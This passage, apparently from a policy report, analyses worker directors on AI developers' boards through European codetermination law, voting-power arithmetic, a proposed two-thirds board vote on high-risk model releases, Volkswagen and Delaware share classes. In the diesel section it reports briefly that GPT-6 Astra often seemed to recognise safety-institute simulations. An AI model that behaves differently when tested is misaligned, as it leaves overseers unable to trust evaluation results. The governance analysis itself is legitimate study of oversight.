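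Standing for one of the ordinary seats is easy, since a list of candidates never needs more than 100 signatures. A developer that created a worker seat voluntarily might make standing harder. If its board kept the right to approve candidates, employees would be choosing among people management already found acceptable.

The counting method affects who wins. When there are competing lists, the 1976 law uses proportional representation, so a list with more than a quarter of the votes is certain to win one of three seats. The *Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz* (2004), a German law that gives employees in smaller companies a third of the seats, uses majority voting. AI researchers who made up 30% of a company's staff could be sure of a seat under proportional representation but might win nothing under majority voting. Proportional representation cannot help them if there is only one seat to fill.

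Under the Government of Sweden's *Board Representation (Private Sector Employees) Act* (1987), local unions that have a collective agreement with the company appoint the employee directors, instead of employees electing them. Staff outside those unions have no say, and a company without a collective agreement has no worker directors. Unions often leave the seats empty. *Sweden*, an article about a report by the union federation PTK and a Swedish body that promotes better boards, reported that three in four seats were unfilled and attributed this to a lack of understanding and training.

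A worker director also needs protection after the election. In Germany, she loses her seat if she stops working for the company, which would give managers a reason to dismiss a critic. The law therefore forbids the company from disadvantaging her, including in her career, because of her board work. Her voters can remove her early, but only if three-quarters of them sign a petition and three-quarters of the votes cast are then for removal. This high threshold protects a director who makes an unpopular decision, but also one who has grown too close to management.

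### Papers and secrecy

German company law gives each member of a supervisory board rights that she can use without the support of other members. She can require the executives to report to the board on any matter concerning the company. She can also demand a meeting within two weeks, and call one herself if the chair refuses.

To use these rights, she has to know there is something to ask about and have time to read the answer. A long test report that arrives the night before a vote is of little use to someone who also has an ordinary job. Waddington and Conchon (2014), in *The UK policy challenges implicit in board-level employee representation*, recommend that worker directors receive training and get papers early enough to take advice and consult one another before they speak at the board.

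Taking advice can be risky, because directors must keep the board's business secret. In August 2000 Knud Grøngaard, a staff-elected director of the Danish financial company RealDanmark, told the head of his union that the board planned merger talks with Danske Bank. The union leader, Allan Bang, told several colleagues. One of them bought RealDanmark shares and made about €180,000 when the companies announced the merger. A court sentenced him to six months in prison, and prosecutors also charged Grøngaard and Bang with passing on inside information.

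The Court of Justice of the European Communities, in *Grongaard & Bang* (2005), held that a worker director could give his union inside information only if this was closely linked to his duties and strictly necessary for them. The Danish courts then had to apply that test. According to *The duty of secrecy of employee representatives* (2010), a briefing by the Danish law firm Gorrissen Federspiel, two lower courts fined the director, Grøngaard, 5,000 kroner, but the Supreme Court cleared him. It gave weight to the merger's importance for staff, up to 3,500 of whom stood to lose their jobs, and to his purpose in talking to Bang, which was to discuss what position to take on the merger.

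A worker director at an AI company might find that defence harder to use. A dangerous release may threaten nobody's job at the company, and news of a delay could move the share price as much as news of a merger. American courts would apply their own rules, but every listed developer has reason to insist on secrecy. The director could still listen to safety researchers who told her what they had found, but she might not be able to show them the summary the board received and ask what was missing. A developer could solve much of this by naming in advance a few safety staff she may consult and binding them to the same secrecy.

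A worker director's duty of loyalty limits how she can use her vote. Gorrissen Federspiel explains that Danish law generally gives worker directors the same standing as other directors and no special duty to look after employees, although the Supreme Court accepted that they may do so. An American worker director who opposed a release would probably need a better reason than her coworkers' dislike of it. At a public benefit corporation, she could cite the company's public purpose.

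### Committees and excluded topics

A German supervisory board can hand much of its work to committees, and the chair can keep directors who aren't on a committee out of its meetings. But the full board must appoint the executives and decide which kinds of transaction need its consent. An AI developer could likewise require the full board, rather than a committee, to decide whether to approve dangerous models.

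In Sweden, when other directors or specially appointed officers prepare a matter for the board, one worker director may attend and take part in the discussion. A similar right at OpenAI might let a worker director attend meetings of the Safety and Security Committee, and perhaps of the staff group that advises on releases. But the Swedish right covers only matters that will later go to the board, so a worker director has no right to attend if the chief executive or a committee makes the final decision.

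Swedish worker directors must also stay out of discussions about collective bargaining, industrial action and any other issue on which a union's interests may conflict with the company's. DeepMind's organisers want a contract that lets staff refuse certain military work. Under a rule like Sweden's, the company could argue that a worker director should sit out any board discussion of a military customer, because the union was bargaining over military work.

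### Board seats in Germany, Sweden and France

IG Metall, the German metalworkers' union, describes three German models of board representation. Workers get a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000, where a tie-break favours shareholders. In coal and steel, workers and shareholders have equal numbers of seats, and an additional neutral member chairs the board.

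| Model | Worker seats | What united worker directors need to win an ordinary vote |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, one-third | A third | Several shareholder directors |
| Germany, near-parity | Half | One shareholder director |
| Germany, coal and steel | Half, not counting the chair | The neutral chair |
| Sweden | Two or three | Several other directors, except on very small boards |

The middle German model is called near-parity because of how the board chooses its chair and breaks ties. A candidate for chair needs the votes of two-thirds of all members. If nobody gets that many, the shareholders' directors choose the chair and the workers' directors choose the vice-chair. If a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair gets an extra vote, which the vice-chair never gets.

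Worker-participation.eu's *Board-level employee representation* reports that worker directors elsewhere in Europe hold from one seat to half the board. More seats do not always bring much more influence. Waddington and Conchon surveyed more than 4,000 worker directors between 2009 and 2012 about what they did at board meetings. Across Europe, 45% said the board only informed or consulted them. The figure was 41% in Germany and Austria, 51% in the Nordic countries, and 81% in France and Luxembourg.

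The survey also asked directors at recently restructured companies how much they had influenced the restructuring. About a third called themselves influential in Germany and Austria, and about the same share did in the Nordic countries, although workers hold half the seats on many German boards and usually a minority on Nordic ones. In France and Luxembourg, 23% did. The directors were judging their own influence, and the German answers combine boards where workers hold a third of the seats with boards where they hold about half. The French group was small and replied before a 2013 law extended worker seats to large private companies. The survey is therefore weak evidence about any one model, but it gives little support to the idea that influence rises in proportion to the number of seats.

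Only 11% of the 37 Dutch respondents felt that the board merely informed or consulted them, even though the directors whom Dutch employees help choose cannot be employees of the company or trade unionists with interests in it. These directors may have more influence partly because other directors see them as less of a threat.

### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter could be pivotal. A voter is pivotal in a combination of voters if the combination has enough votes to pass a proposal but would not have enough without that voter. A voter's index is the number of combinations in which they are pivotal, divided by the total of these counts for all voters. Directors who always vote together count as one voter.

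If four directors on a board of seven vote as a bloc, they decide every proposal, because passing one takes four votes. A worker director among the other three can never change the result, so the bloc's index is 1 and the worker's is 0. If all seven directors made up their own minds, each would have an index of one-seventh. The other six could vote in 64 different ways, and the worker would be pivotal in the 20 (31%) that split three–three.

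Now suppose the other six directors form two blocs of three, A and B.

| Combination in favour | Votes | Who can make it fail by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | Either bloc |
| A and the worker | 4 | Either of them |
| B and the worker | 4 | Either of them |
| A, B and the worker | 7 | Nobody |

The worker director and the two blocs of three directors each have two of the six marks, so she has a third of the voting power with a seventh of the seats. She has as much power as either bloc because each of the three needs one ally to win, and either of the other two can be that ally.

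The largest German near-parity boards have ten directors on each side. If both sides are united, every disputed vote is tied and the chair's second vote settles it for the shareholders. The workers' power index is therefore 0, although they hold half the seats. They win only if a shareholder director votes with them or abstains. An abstention is enough because ordinary decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, so the workers would win ten to nine. If one shareholder director other than the chair regularly votes independently, then she, the nine other shareholder directors and the ten worker directors each have an index of one-third, because any two of them can outvote the third. Worker directors on such a board should therefore focus on the shareholder director who is most open to persuasion.

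The last example has ten directors, four of them elected by workers, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the board, or seven votes. If the other six vote together, they are one vote short, so the workers can block any proposal as long as they stay united. Each side needs the other to pass a proposal, so each has an index of one-half. With a simple majority, the six would win every time and the workers' index would be 0.

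If such a rule required two-thirds of the votes cast, the proposal would pass by six votes to three with one worker director absent. Requiring the votes of two-thirds of all directors, present or not, would prevent this.

An obvious weakness of the index is that it treats every combination of voters as equally likely. Real directors have habits and loyalties, and they often agree before a vote. A worker director with an index of 0 may still change minds by explaining what a failed test means, although the directors she has to persuade know they can ignore her.

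### Why the voting rule can matter more than the number of seats

On the board of seven with a bloc of four, the workers' index would stay at 0 even if they had two or three seats. Requiring two-thirds of the board for a particular decision would help even a single worker director, because the decision would need five votes and the bloc would have to find one more. The worker's index would be one-tenth if the other two directors voted independently, and one-fifth if they always voted together, equal to the pair's combined index.

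Swedish law treats this combination as a possible problem for companies. A company whose own rules require more than a simple majority for board decisions can ask a tribunal to exempt it from having worker directors. The company must show that worker directors would cause material inconvenience that it cannot otherwise avoid, and the tribunal must find employees another source of information and influence. A higher voting threshold can give employees a veto even with a few seats, which may matter little to a company when a simple majority decides.

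A supermajority requirement gives a lasting veto only if the threshold does not drop after a failed vote. To appoint an executive, a German near-parity board first needs the votes of two-thirds of its members. On a board of 20 that is 14 votes, so the ten shareholder directors must win over four worker directors. If they fail, a committee of two directors from each side has a month to propose a candidate. The board then needs only 11 votes, and if the second vote also fails, the chair gets an extra vote in the next one. United shareholder directors can therefore always get their way in the end, though the workers gain a month and a chance to bargain.

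Worker-elected directors can't vote on model releases that never come to the board, so a developer would also have to make releases a reserved matter, meaning a decision that needs the board's approval. Germany requires every company with a supervisory board to have some reserved matters, but largely leaves the list to the company's charter or the supervisory board. On a near-parity board, the shareholders' directors can control the board's list with the chair's casting vote, so a reserved matter that protects workers is safer in the charter.

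Shareholders may also be able to overrule the board. When a German supervisory board refuses its consent, the executives can appeal to the shareholders, who can grant it with three-quarters of the votes cast. If American developers had the same rule, Musk could overrule SpaceX's directors by himself, provided he still has nearly four-fifths of the votes. Zuckerberg, with about three-fifths of Meta's votes, would usually need support from other shareholders. German law also lets the shareholders' directors on a parent company's board decide some matters without the workers' directors, including how the parent votes on appointing or dismissing the directors of certain large subsidiaries. Under a rule like this, workers on the parent's board could not use their seats to protect directors of a subsidiary like DeepMind who had refused a contract.

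### A rule for high-risk releases

A developer could put the following rule in its charter.

1. A model is high-risk if the company's tests, or those of any outside evaluator who has examined it, cannot rule out that it has reached a level of danger for which the company's own policy requires special safeguards.
2. Only named testers, at most 200 of them, may use a high-risk model until two-thirds of all directors approve wider use. The approval must list who may use the model and with which safeguards. Adding a group of users or removing a safeguard needs another vote.
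3. Directors must receive the full test results, and any written objections from staff, at least ten days before they vote. They must vote within 21 days of the executives' request.
4. If the request fails, an outside evaluator has 30 days to check the safeguards. If the evaluator finds that they meet the company's published standard, directors vote again within a week and a simple majority is enough. Otherwise the model stays with the testers until the executives improve the safeguards and ask again.
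5. Executives may restrict or withdraw a model at once, without a vote.
6. Two-thirds of all directors must agree to any change in this rule, in the company's danger levels or in the choice of evaluator.

On the board of ten, the four worker directors could stop a release at the first vote, but the other six could approve it at the second vote if the evaluator was satisfied.

**Delay.** If OpenAI had finished its test results for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September 2026, the ten days' notice would have moved the launch from 3 September to 11 September at the earliest. A failed first vote would delay it further, since the full procedure can last up to 58 days. That is close to the two-month delay that was just long enough to save the supplier's investment in the earlier invented example. A developer with less cash might find even a 58-day delay hard to afford.

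Frequent updates would be a bigger problem, because directors who had to vote on every small correction would soon approve them in batches without reading the results. The rule therefore needs an exception for a new version that scores no worse than the approved one on any measure of danger or reliability. GPT-6.1 Astra would not have qualified, because it did worse than its predecessor on two of OpenAI's own tests.

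Executives could not avoid the rule by relabelling a launch as a preview, a trial or an internal tool, because the rule depends on who can use the model. Employees need approval to use it as a coding agent, and a cloud partner needs approval too. Under such a rule, Microsoft could not have put GPT-4 into Bing five weeks early unless an existing contract already gave it that right. Executives also could not count thousands of staff as testers, because the rule allows only 200.

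They would have more success with the tests. If the company's staff reported that a model was safely below the danger level, and no outsider had examined it, the vote would never take place. Giving any two directors the power to send a model to the evaluator would make this harder. A worker director would be well placed to use this power because a colleague who doubted the results could tell her, though she would still need a second director to agree.

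**Deadlock.** Four united worker directors could hold up a safe model to win something unrelated, such as a pay rise. The evaluator limits how long they can do this, but also limits their veto when their worries are sincere. Because the evaluator has this power, the executives should not choose it alone. If the directors could not agree on an evaluator, or it missed its deadline, the model would stay with the testers. That favours caution, but it also gives anyone who wants to stop a release a reason to obstruct the choice of evaluator. The company would therefore need to appoint an evaluator and a substitute before it had a model ready for release.

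The rule works less well once a model is on sale. Withdrawing it requires either the executives' agreement or a majority of the board, so the four worker directors would need two more votes. If every approval expired after a year, or after a serious incident, the executives would have to win two-thirds of the board again to keep the model available. Customers who had built their businesses on it would object, with some justification, and directors might feel they had to renew.

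The rule also doesn't cover every deployment decision that might worry employees. A model can fall well below the danger level and still help a government sort through intercepted messages. Worker directors who wanted a say over such uses would need a separate reserved matter for military and surveillance customers that applied regardless of the model's test results.

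## What European experience with worker directors shows

No AI developer has a track record with rules like these, but some German companies have had worker directors since the early 1950s, and economists have compared them with companies that have none. The comparison is difficult because companies with worker directors also tend to be larger and more unionised, and either difference could explain why they pay better. The most convincing studies therefore use a change in the law that gave otherwise similar companies different boards.

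### German companies founded around August 1994

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) used such a change in Germany to estimate the effects of worker directors. From 1952 almost every German stock corporation, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on its supervisory board. In 1994 the government wanted to end this for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house of parliament, wanted to keep it. They agreed at the last minute to drop the rule only for small companies registered on or after 10 August 1994. Those companies can't have worker directors unless they grow past 500 employees, while small corporations registered earlier must still have them.

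Jäger and colleagues compared corporations registered in the two years before the cutoff with those registered in the two years after. They took wages from social security records running to 2014, and output and assets from company accounts for 2006 to 2014. They left out East German companies and those with fewer than ten full-time employees.

Companies founded in 1993 might differ from those founded in 1995 for reasons unrelated to their boards. To check this, the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed. They also found no rush to register after the cutoff and no lasting difference in how many companies survived. The law did change who sat on boards. Among small listed companies, workers held about 30% of board seats in the older group and 3% in the newer one.

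The table gives the estimated effect of having worker directors. The last column shows the approximate range of values consistent with the data, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, compared with what the same workers would earn elsewhere | +0.4% to +1.1% | −3% to +4% |
| Workers' share of the value the company adds | About −3 percentage points | −9 to +3 points |
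| Value added per worker | +2% to +8% | −20% to +35% |
| Fixed assets per worker, such as buildings, machines and patents | +56% to +80% | −10% to +200% |

The wage result is the most precise. Giving workers a third of the board seats did not noticeably raise pay, and it did not narrow the gap between high and low earners. Worker directors also did not appear to get employees a larger share when a company did well. Among companies without worker directors, one that was 10% more productive paid about 0.7% more, and the figure was almost the same for companies with them.

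The result for fixed assets is much less certain, though it runs against the theory that investors hold back when workers gain power. The increase per worker narrowly passes the usual tests of statistical significance, by a wider margin in some versions than in others, and the increase in total fixed assets doesn't pass them. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* has a stronger title than these numbers justify. The results are better evidence that worker directors don't drive investment away than that they increase it by half.

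Jäger and colleagues found no sign that profits were higher or lower at companies with worker directors. In an earlier version of *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) also reported no clear effect on profitability, borrowing or the cost of debt. Their later data do not include dividends because most of these corporations are not publicly traded.

One possible explanation for why worker directors favour investment comes from Berthold Huber, a worker director at Siemens, who told a German newspaper in 2004 that codetermination opposes short-term shareholder interests and protects a company's future through investment and innovation. A less flattering one is that managers like to run bigger companies, and worker directors help them spend money that shareholders would rather receive as dividends. The data can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

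The study covers small companies where workers hold a minority of board seats. Fewer than 7% of the newer corporations ever had 500 employees, while Anthropic has more than 5,000. German workers also have sector-wide unions and works councils, with or without board seats. The estimates therefore show what a few worker directors add to a system that already gives employees a lot of influence, and American AI staff have no such system.

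### Finland and Norway

A 1991 Finnish law gave employees at companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation, either on a board or on an advisory council. The law was meant mainly to improve communication, and it let employees speak to management but gave them little formal power. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) compares how outcomes changed at companies covered by the law and at companies outside it.

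Productivity rose at the companies the law covered. These companies also dismissed fewer people during the recession that followed, but their employees were no less likely to resign. The 2021 version by Harju and colleagues found at most small improvements in other measures of job quality. It also found more limited effects from a 2008 law that added shop-floor representation.

The method assumes that large and small companies would have changed in the same way without the law. This is easier to doubt in a severe recession, which may affect them differently. Still, the result fits the idea that managers make better decisions when employees tell them what is going wrong. Representation did not reduce resignations, so the result also does not support the worry that a board seat would replace employees' threat to quit.

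In Norway, employees at many companies get board seats only if they ask for them, so companies with and without worker directors differ from the start. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) comb​ined records of workers, companies and boards, and found that someone who moves to a company with worker directors earns more and faces less risk to her earnings.

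The advantage in pay and earnings protection disappeared once Blandhol and colleagues accounted for company size and union membership. Companies with worker directors were considerably larger and more unionised, and large or unionised companies pay more and protect earnings better anyway. They concluded that workers would not benefit from a law requiring board seats for workers. That conclusion goes too far if it covers anything besides pay and earnings risk. A worker director who persuaded her board to fix a dangerous machine, for example, would help her colleagues in a way that wage records do not show.

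### The lower market value of near-parity companies

The best-known evidence against worker directors concerns share prices. Gorton and Schmid's *Class Struggle Inside the Firm* (2002) found that the stock market valued German companies where workers had half the board seats 26% lower than companies where they had a third, though the extra seats may not have caused the whole difference. The study, revised as *Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (2004), suggests that employees take more of the company's surplus and may also want the company to pursue different goals than shareholders do.

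The effect of near-parity boards on a company's value is hard to isolate, because German companies get them when they pass 2,000 employees, and a company of that size probably differs from a smaller one in other ways. It may own old factories or sell to a shrinking market, and investors would value it less for these reasons whatever the makeup of its board. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure.

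Comparing only companies close to the threshold would help, but Jäger and colleagues point out that a company partly chooses the size of its workforce, and that one just above the threshold this year may be below it next year. The 1994 comparison depends instead on when a company registered, which nobody could change afterwards, so it gives much better grounds for judging whether worker directors caused a difference.

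The two studies could both be right, because one measures the effect of raising workers' share of board seats from zero to a third, and the other from a third to half. Older research on more powerful worker directors is mixed. According to Jäger and colleagues, a 1981 study by Jan Svejnar found that average wages rose by about 6% in German coal and steel after the industries got parity in 1951, while a later study of the 1976 near-parity law found only small effects on labour costs.

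A lower share price is also not proof of a bad decision, since a delay that protects the public can still cost shareholders money.

### Risk-taking and misconduct

None of the studies above measured whether companies with worker directors sold fewer dangerous products or broke fewer laws. Such conduct is harder to study than wages, which governments record every year, because companies can hide evidence such as test results.

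Lin, Schmid and Xuan, in *Employee Representation and Financial Leverage* (2018), found that near-parity boards led German companies to borrow more, because banks offered them better terms. Their explanation was that banks and employees both lose a lot if a company collapses, and neither gains as much as shareholders do when a gamble pays off. Worker directors who think this way might oppose a release that could bankrupt an AI developer, but they would not have the same reason to oppose a profitable release that harmed other people.

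In a 2019 study of large German companies, Scholz and Vitols found that those with stronger codetermination were more likely to set targets for reducing pollution. This is only a correlation, and a company can set a target without meeting it.

A more direct study could compare the number of product recalls, environmental fines and tax penalties at corporations registered just before and just after the August 1994 cutoff. But most of these corporations are small, and serious cases might be too rare to reveal a difference. For now, a single large company offers more evidence on worker directors and dangerous products, because its board has faced both a threat to its workers and a fraud against the public.

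### Volkswagen's plants and the two-thirds rule

Volkswagen's workers have an unusually strong veto over decisions about plants. Under the 1960 law that privatised the company, two-thirds of the supervisory board must approve the "establishment or relocation" of a plant. The law doesn't explicitly mention closures, but it is widely understood to cover them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Volkswagen says cutting 100,000 jobs by end of decade*. Workers hold half of the 20 seats, so even if all the other directors supported a closure, at least four worker directors would also have to vote for it. At other German carmakers, a simple majority would ordinarily be enough.

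The workers also have an ally in the state of Lower Saxony, which has 20% of the shareholder votes and two seats on the board, and wants to keep jobs in the region. When its two directors vote with the workers' ten, they can defeat any proposal, even one that needs only a simple majority.

In late 2024 Volkswagen's unions accepted 35,000 job cuts in return for management's promise to avoid closing German plants. Less than two years later, TimesLIVE's *VW stakeholders meet to decide future of embattled car giant* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Oliver Blume, was considering closing four German plants and cutting a total of 100,000 jobs.

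The board discussed his plan on 9 July 2026. *Tensions rise at Volkswagen as workers demand clarity on factory closures* (Simsek, 2026) cites a German newspaper's report that the board rejected the plan by 12 votes to seven. With one seat vacant, we would expect that result if the workers and Lower Saxony voted together. In a statement published by Volkswagen Group (2026), however, Blume said that he sensed broad support and that the discussions had been constructive, despite some controversial positions.

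Management then considered asking the shareholders to overrule the board by a three-quarters majority, according to Reuters' *Can Volkswagen sidestep board opposition to push through its overhaul?* Workers have no vote among the shareholders. The Porsche and Piëch families' holding company has 53.3% of the votes, Qatar 17% and other investors 9.7%, so together they could outvote Lower Saxony.

The Volkswagen law normally requires more than 80% approval for major steps such as spinning off a division, which gives Lower Saxony a veto there too. Management could have argued that the three-quarters rule took precedence, but that would probably have led to a long legal dispute. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Supervisory board approves Volkswagen rescue plan* reported that management had also threatened to spin off the core Volkswagen brand to neutralise the veto.

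On 3 September the board approved a revised plan unanimously. Volkswagen Group's *Supervisory Board approves Future Plan 2030* sets out the terms:

- The group will cut about 50,000 positions, on top of about 50,000 cuts agreed earlier. The total is roughly 15% of its staff worldwide.
- The board accepts that it cannot currently secure competitive production for the plants in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm, starting at different dates between 2031 and 2034.
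- Management will look for other uses for the four plants and prepare a plan for European production by the end of June 2027.
- The board will give up some of its rights to approve decisions in advance, and keep them only for measures that matter to the whole group.

ETV Bharat's *Volkswagen Board Approves Cutting 50,000 More Jobs* (2026) reported that the plan would end car production at the four plants, but the workers' leaders on the board, Christiane Benner and Daniela Cavallo, said they had given up no plant and the board had approved no closure. They also claimed to have fought off an attack on codetermination, because the spin-off was no longer planned, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Volkswagen-Aufsichtsrat segnet Sanierungspaket ab* (2026). Both accounts are defensible, because the plants stay open for now but will run out of cars to build unless someone finds them new work.

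By late November the dispute had moved to wage talks. The Straits Times' *Volkswagen confronts union over costs in face of strike threat* reports that management wanted to freeze German workers' pay in 2027 and 2028, and that the union said strikes could start on 1 January. The union argues that the new cuts break the 2024 agreement. More than 40,000 people work at the four plants, and Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *VW-Chef Blume will schnelle Lösungen für bedrohte Werke* (2026) reports that Blume promised them clarity by the summer.

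The worker directors were in a strong position. The decision had to come to them, they understood it, and their voters badly wanted them to resist. The unions did complain, however, that staff had learned of the 100,000 cuts from the press. The directors won time and better terms but did not secure the plants' future. A veto could not make the plants profitable, and Volkswagen expected an operating margin of no more than 1% in 2026, down from 5.9% in 2024.

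The agreement to reduce the board's approval rights may matter more in the long run. Benner and Cavallo protected the workers' seats and their veto over plants, but worker directors will vote on fewer other decisions. Worker directors at an AI company could lose influence in the same way if they agreed, during a crisis, to shorten the list of releases that need the board's approval.

### The diesel fraud

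In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. About 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide contained software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned up its pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion.

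Workers held half the seats on the supervisory board throughout. When the scandal broke, the acting chair was Berthold Huber, the union leader who had praised codetermination's long-term outlook in 2004. A few months earlier, the worker directors had backed the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, when the board's previous chair tried to push him out. They had enough authority to question Winterkorn about diesel engines if they had known what to ask.

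Some of the employees who elected Volkswagen's worker directors knew about the software. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted in its guilty plea, engineers objected to it in 2006, and managers told them to carry on. Nobody has shown that the objections reached the worker directors. The two-thirds rule did not help, because it covered decisions about plants and the software never came to a vote. The first public evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who measured the cars' emissions on the road and published their results in 2014.

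It is harder to say what the worker directors would have done if an engineer had told them about the fraud. Stopping it would have saved the company enormous costs later, but it would also have threatened diesel sales, on which many of their voters' jobs depended. The people breathing the fumes had no vote at Volkswagen. Some of the workers' leaders had also been close to management. In 2008 a court convicted Klaus Volkert, a former head of the works council who had sat on the supervisory board, over nearly €2 million in secret bonuses from the company.

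AI developers could face a similar problem. GPT-6 Astra often seemed to recognise when it was in one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, although nobody has suggested that OpenAI designed it to cheat. A worker director might then learn as little from a company's own tests as Volkswagen's directors would have learned from laboratory emissions figures.

### Applying this to a frontier developer

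The German and Norwegian wage studies give reason to doubt that a worker director would drain money from an AI company. Giving workers a third of board seats did not noticeably raise wages in Germany, so giving them one seat in seven at Anthropic probably would not either. But AI researchers already earn a great deal and often own stock, so they have less need than a German factory worker for a director to win them a pay rise. The studies do not measure whether staff would use a seat to make their shares more valuable.

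If worker directors at a frontier developer supported more long-term investment, as their German counterparts may do, they could make it harder for the company to act cautiously. Such investment largely means chips and data centres, so they would help commit the company to fixed payments that make a later delay expensive.

Finland's experience applies better to AI developers, since a safety researcher can bring useful information to a board without controlling any votes. But the Finnish law worked through communication, and managers have little reason to resist learning how to raise productivity. They may be much less eager to hear that they should not release a finished model.

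The veto that Volkswagen's worker directors have over plants would be hard to copy at companies that founders control. It relies on a special law and on the support of Lower Saxony, a state with a fifth of the shareholder votes, and management still came close to bypassing the worker directors. Worker directors at Meta or SpaceX would have no comparable ally among the shareholders. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust might become such an ally, but workers and trustees would have to agree about a model's release as Volkswagen's workers and Lower Saxony agree about jobs.

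The workers' motive is even harder to transfer to AI developers. Volkswagen's workers fought for plants where they and their neighbours earned a living. A decision to release a dangerous model looks more like the diesel fraud, since staff may profit from it while strangers are harmed. During the fraud, worker directors held half the seats on the board but received no warning from the engineers who had objected. A rule that sent staff's written objections straight to the board, like the one in the invented charter for high-risk releases, might have helped them more in 2006 than extra seats.

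## How AI developers could be given worker directors under existing law

An AI developer could create a worker director through its charter, the founding document that sets out its share classes and their rights. The charter could also require that staff objections reach the board. Most frontier developers are American, and American law allows worker directors but does not require them. Germany and France require them at many large companies, but only at those registered there, so a foreign developer would not be covered just because it had an office in Munich or Paris.

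### An employee share class in Delaware

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and only that class can remove those directors without cause. If employees held such a class, founders with most of the ordinary votes could not dismiss the employees' director merely for opposing them. The charter can also set qualifications for this director, such as working for the company and not managing anyone.

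The shares need not have any financial value. At Giant Food, a supermarket company, two families each elected half the board. In 1949 they created a single $10 share, with no right to dividends, whose holder chose a fifth director to break ties. One family later challenged the share. In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (Herrmann, 1966), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company may issue stock that carries only voting rights.

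The case also shows why it matters who holds such a share. The families gave it to the company's lawyer, who used it to elect himself to the board. In 1964 he voted it with one family's shares to give himself a 15-year executive contract, and the board made him president by three votes to two. If managers could choose who held an employee share, they might pick someone who would side with them. Four of Giant's five directors could also cancel the share at any time by paying back the $10. Employees should try to keep such a clause out of the terms of their own share.

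United Airlines, another Delaware corporation, has worker directors. United Airlines' *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes two special shares, one held by the pilots' union and one by the machinists' union. Each union elects a director every year and can remove that director at will. According to UAL (the former name of United's parent company), only the pilots' council may hold the pilots' share, so the union can't sell it to an investor. Ordinary shareholders elected 11 directors in May 2026, according to United Airlines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), so the unions have two of the board's 13 votes.

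United's two union directors sit only on its public responsibility committee. The airline's board does not class them as independent, because they are employees with union ties, and Nasdaq requires independent directors on some committees, such as audit. Nasdaq has no such rule for safety committees, so an employee could join Anthropic's safety committee.

The airline's unions got their board seats through a buyout. Rutgers' *UAL Corporation* describes a deal in which employees were to accept large wage cuts in return for guaranteed seats and 53% of the stock. Employees lost their majority stake long ago, but the unions still have their seats.

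Anthropic has a class of stock for employees, Class E, but its holders have no reported right to elect a director. A company could create a class for that purpose by issuing one share to each employee, regardless of salary or charitable pledges, and taking it back when the employee leaves. Alternatively, it could issue a single share to an employee council and require the council to vote for the winner of a staff ballot. The charter would need to define who counts as an employee. It should also let staff fill a vacancy, because Delaware's default rule gives that power to the remaining directors elected by the same class, and a class with only one seat would have none. The charter could also guarantee the employee-elected director a place on the safety committee.

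Delaware lets a charter give some directors more votes than others. Suppose Anthropic's board had one worker director with two votes and six other directors with one each. The trust's four directors would have four of the eight votes, which is not a majority. If a release needed the board's approval, the worker director and the two directors not chosen by the trust could block it together.

*Venture Capital* (2019), a blog post for corporate lawyers, draws on a law firm's memo to argue that a contract giving one director a veto may be a form of unequal voting, which has to be in the company's charter. If a chief executive promised in a staff agreement that no dangerous model would launch without the worker director's consent, the company might therefore be unable to keep that promise.

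### Who would have to approve the new class

The board must first propose the change. Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of all the voting stock must then approve it, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against it. Any class whose special rights the change would harm also gets a separate vote. Many charters already let directors issue preferred stock on terms they choose, and a board with that power may be able to create an employee class without asking shareholders.

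At Anthropic, a board mostly chosen by the trust would have to propose the class, and any four founders could then pass or block it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. The trust would probably get a separate vote if the new seat, or a director with extra votes, took away its control of the board. Public investors probably would not get a separate vote merely because their influence had shrunk. At OpenAI, the Foundation would have to give up part of its power to appoint directors.

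A staff right to a board seat written into the charter would be harder to take away than a seat the founders filled with the staff's candidate, because the founders could choose someone else at the next election. If the charter also requires two-thirds of directors to approve a high-risk release, a simple majority cannot repeal that rule later, because Delaware law requires the same two-thirds vote to do so.

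### Which developers German and French law would cover

| Country | Employees needed | Do staff abroad count? | Worker directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | More than 500 | Generally not | A third of the board |
| Germany | More than 2,000 | Generally not | Half the board |
| France | 1,000 in France, or 5,000 worldwide | Only towards the 5,000 | At least one, or two if the board has more than eight members |

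A Frankfurt court counted staff abroad toward the workforce thresholds for worker directors in 2015, but later German rulings have excluded them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice also allowed Germany to deny employees of foreign subsidiaries a vote in elections for worker directors, after a shareholder in the travel company TUI challenged the rule. A German developer with 400 researchers in Berlin and 3,000 in California could therefore have no worker directors.

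French law counts staff abroad, but it applies only if the parent company has its registered office in France. It therefore does not cover Anthropic, even though Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees.

The law also appears not to cover Mistral, the best-known French developer. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a flexible type of company that is not required to have worker directors, and it had well under 1,000 employees in 2025. To list on a stock exchange, it would have to become an ordinary stock corporation. The law would then apply once Mistral had at least 1,000 permanent staff in France at two consecutive year-ends. Until then, its elected works council can send members to the board, or to another body named in the company's rules, but they cannot vote.

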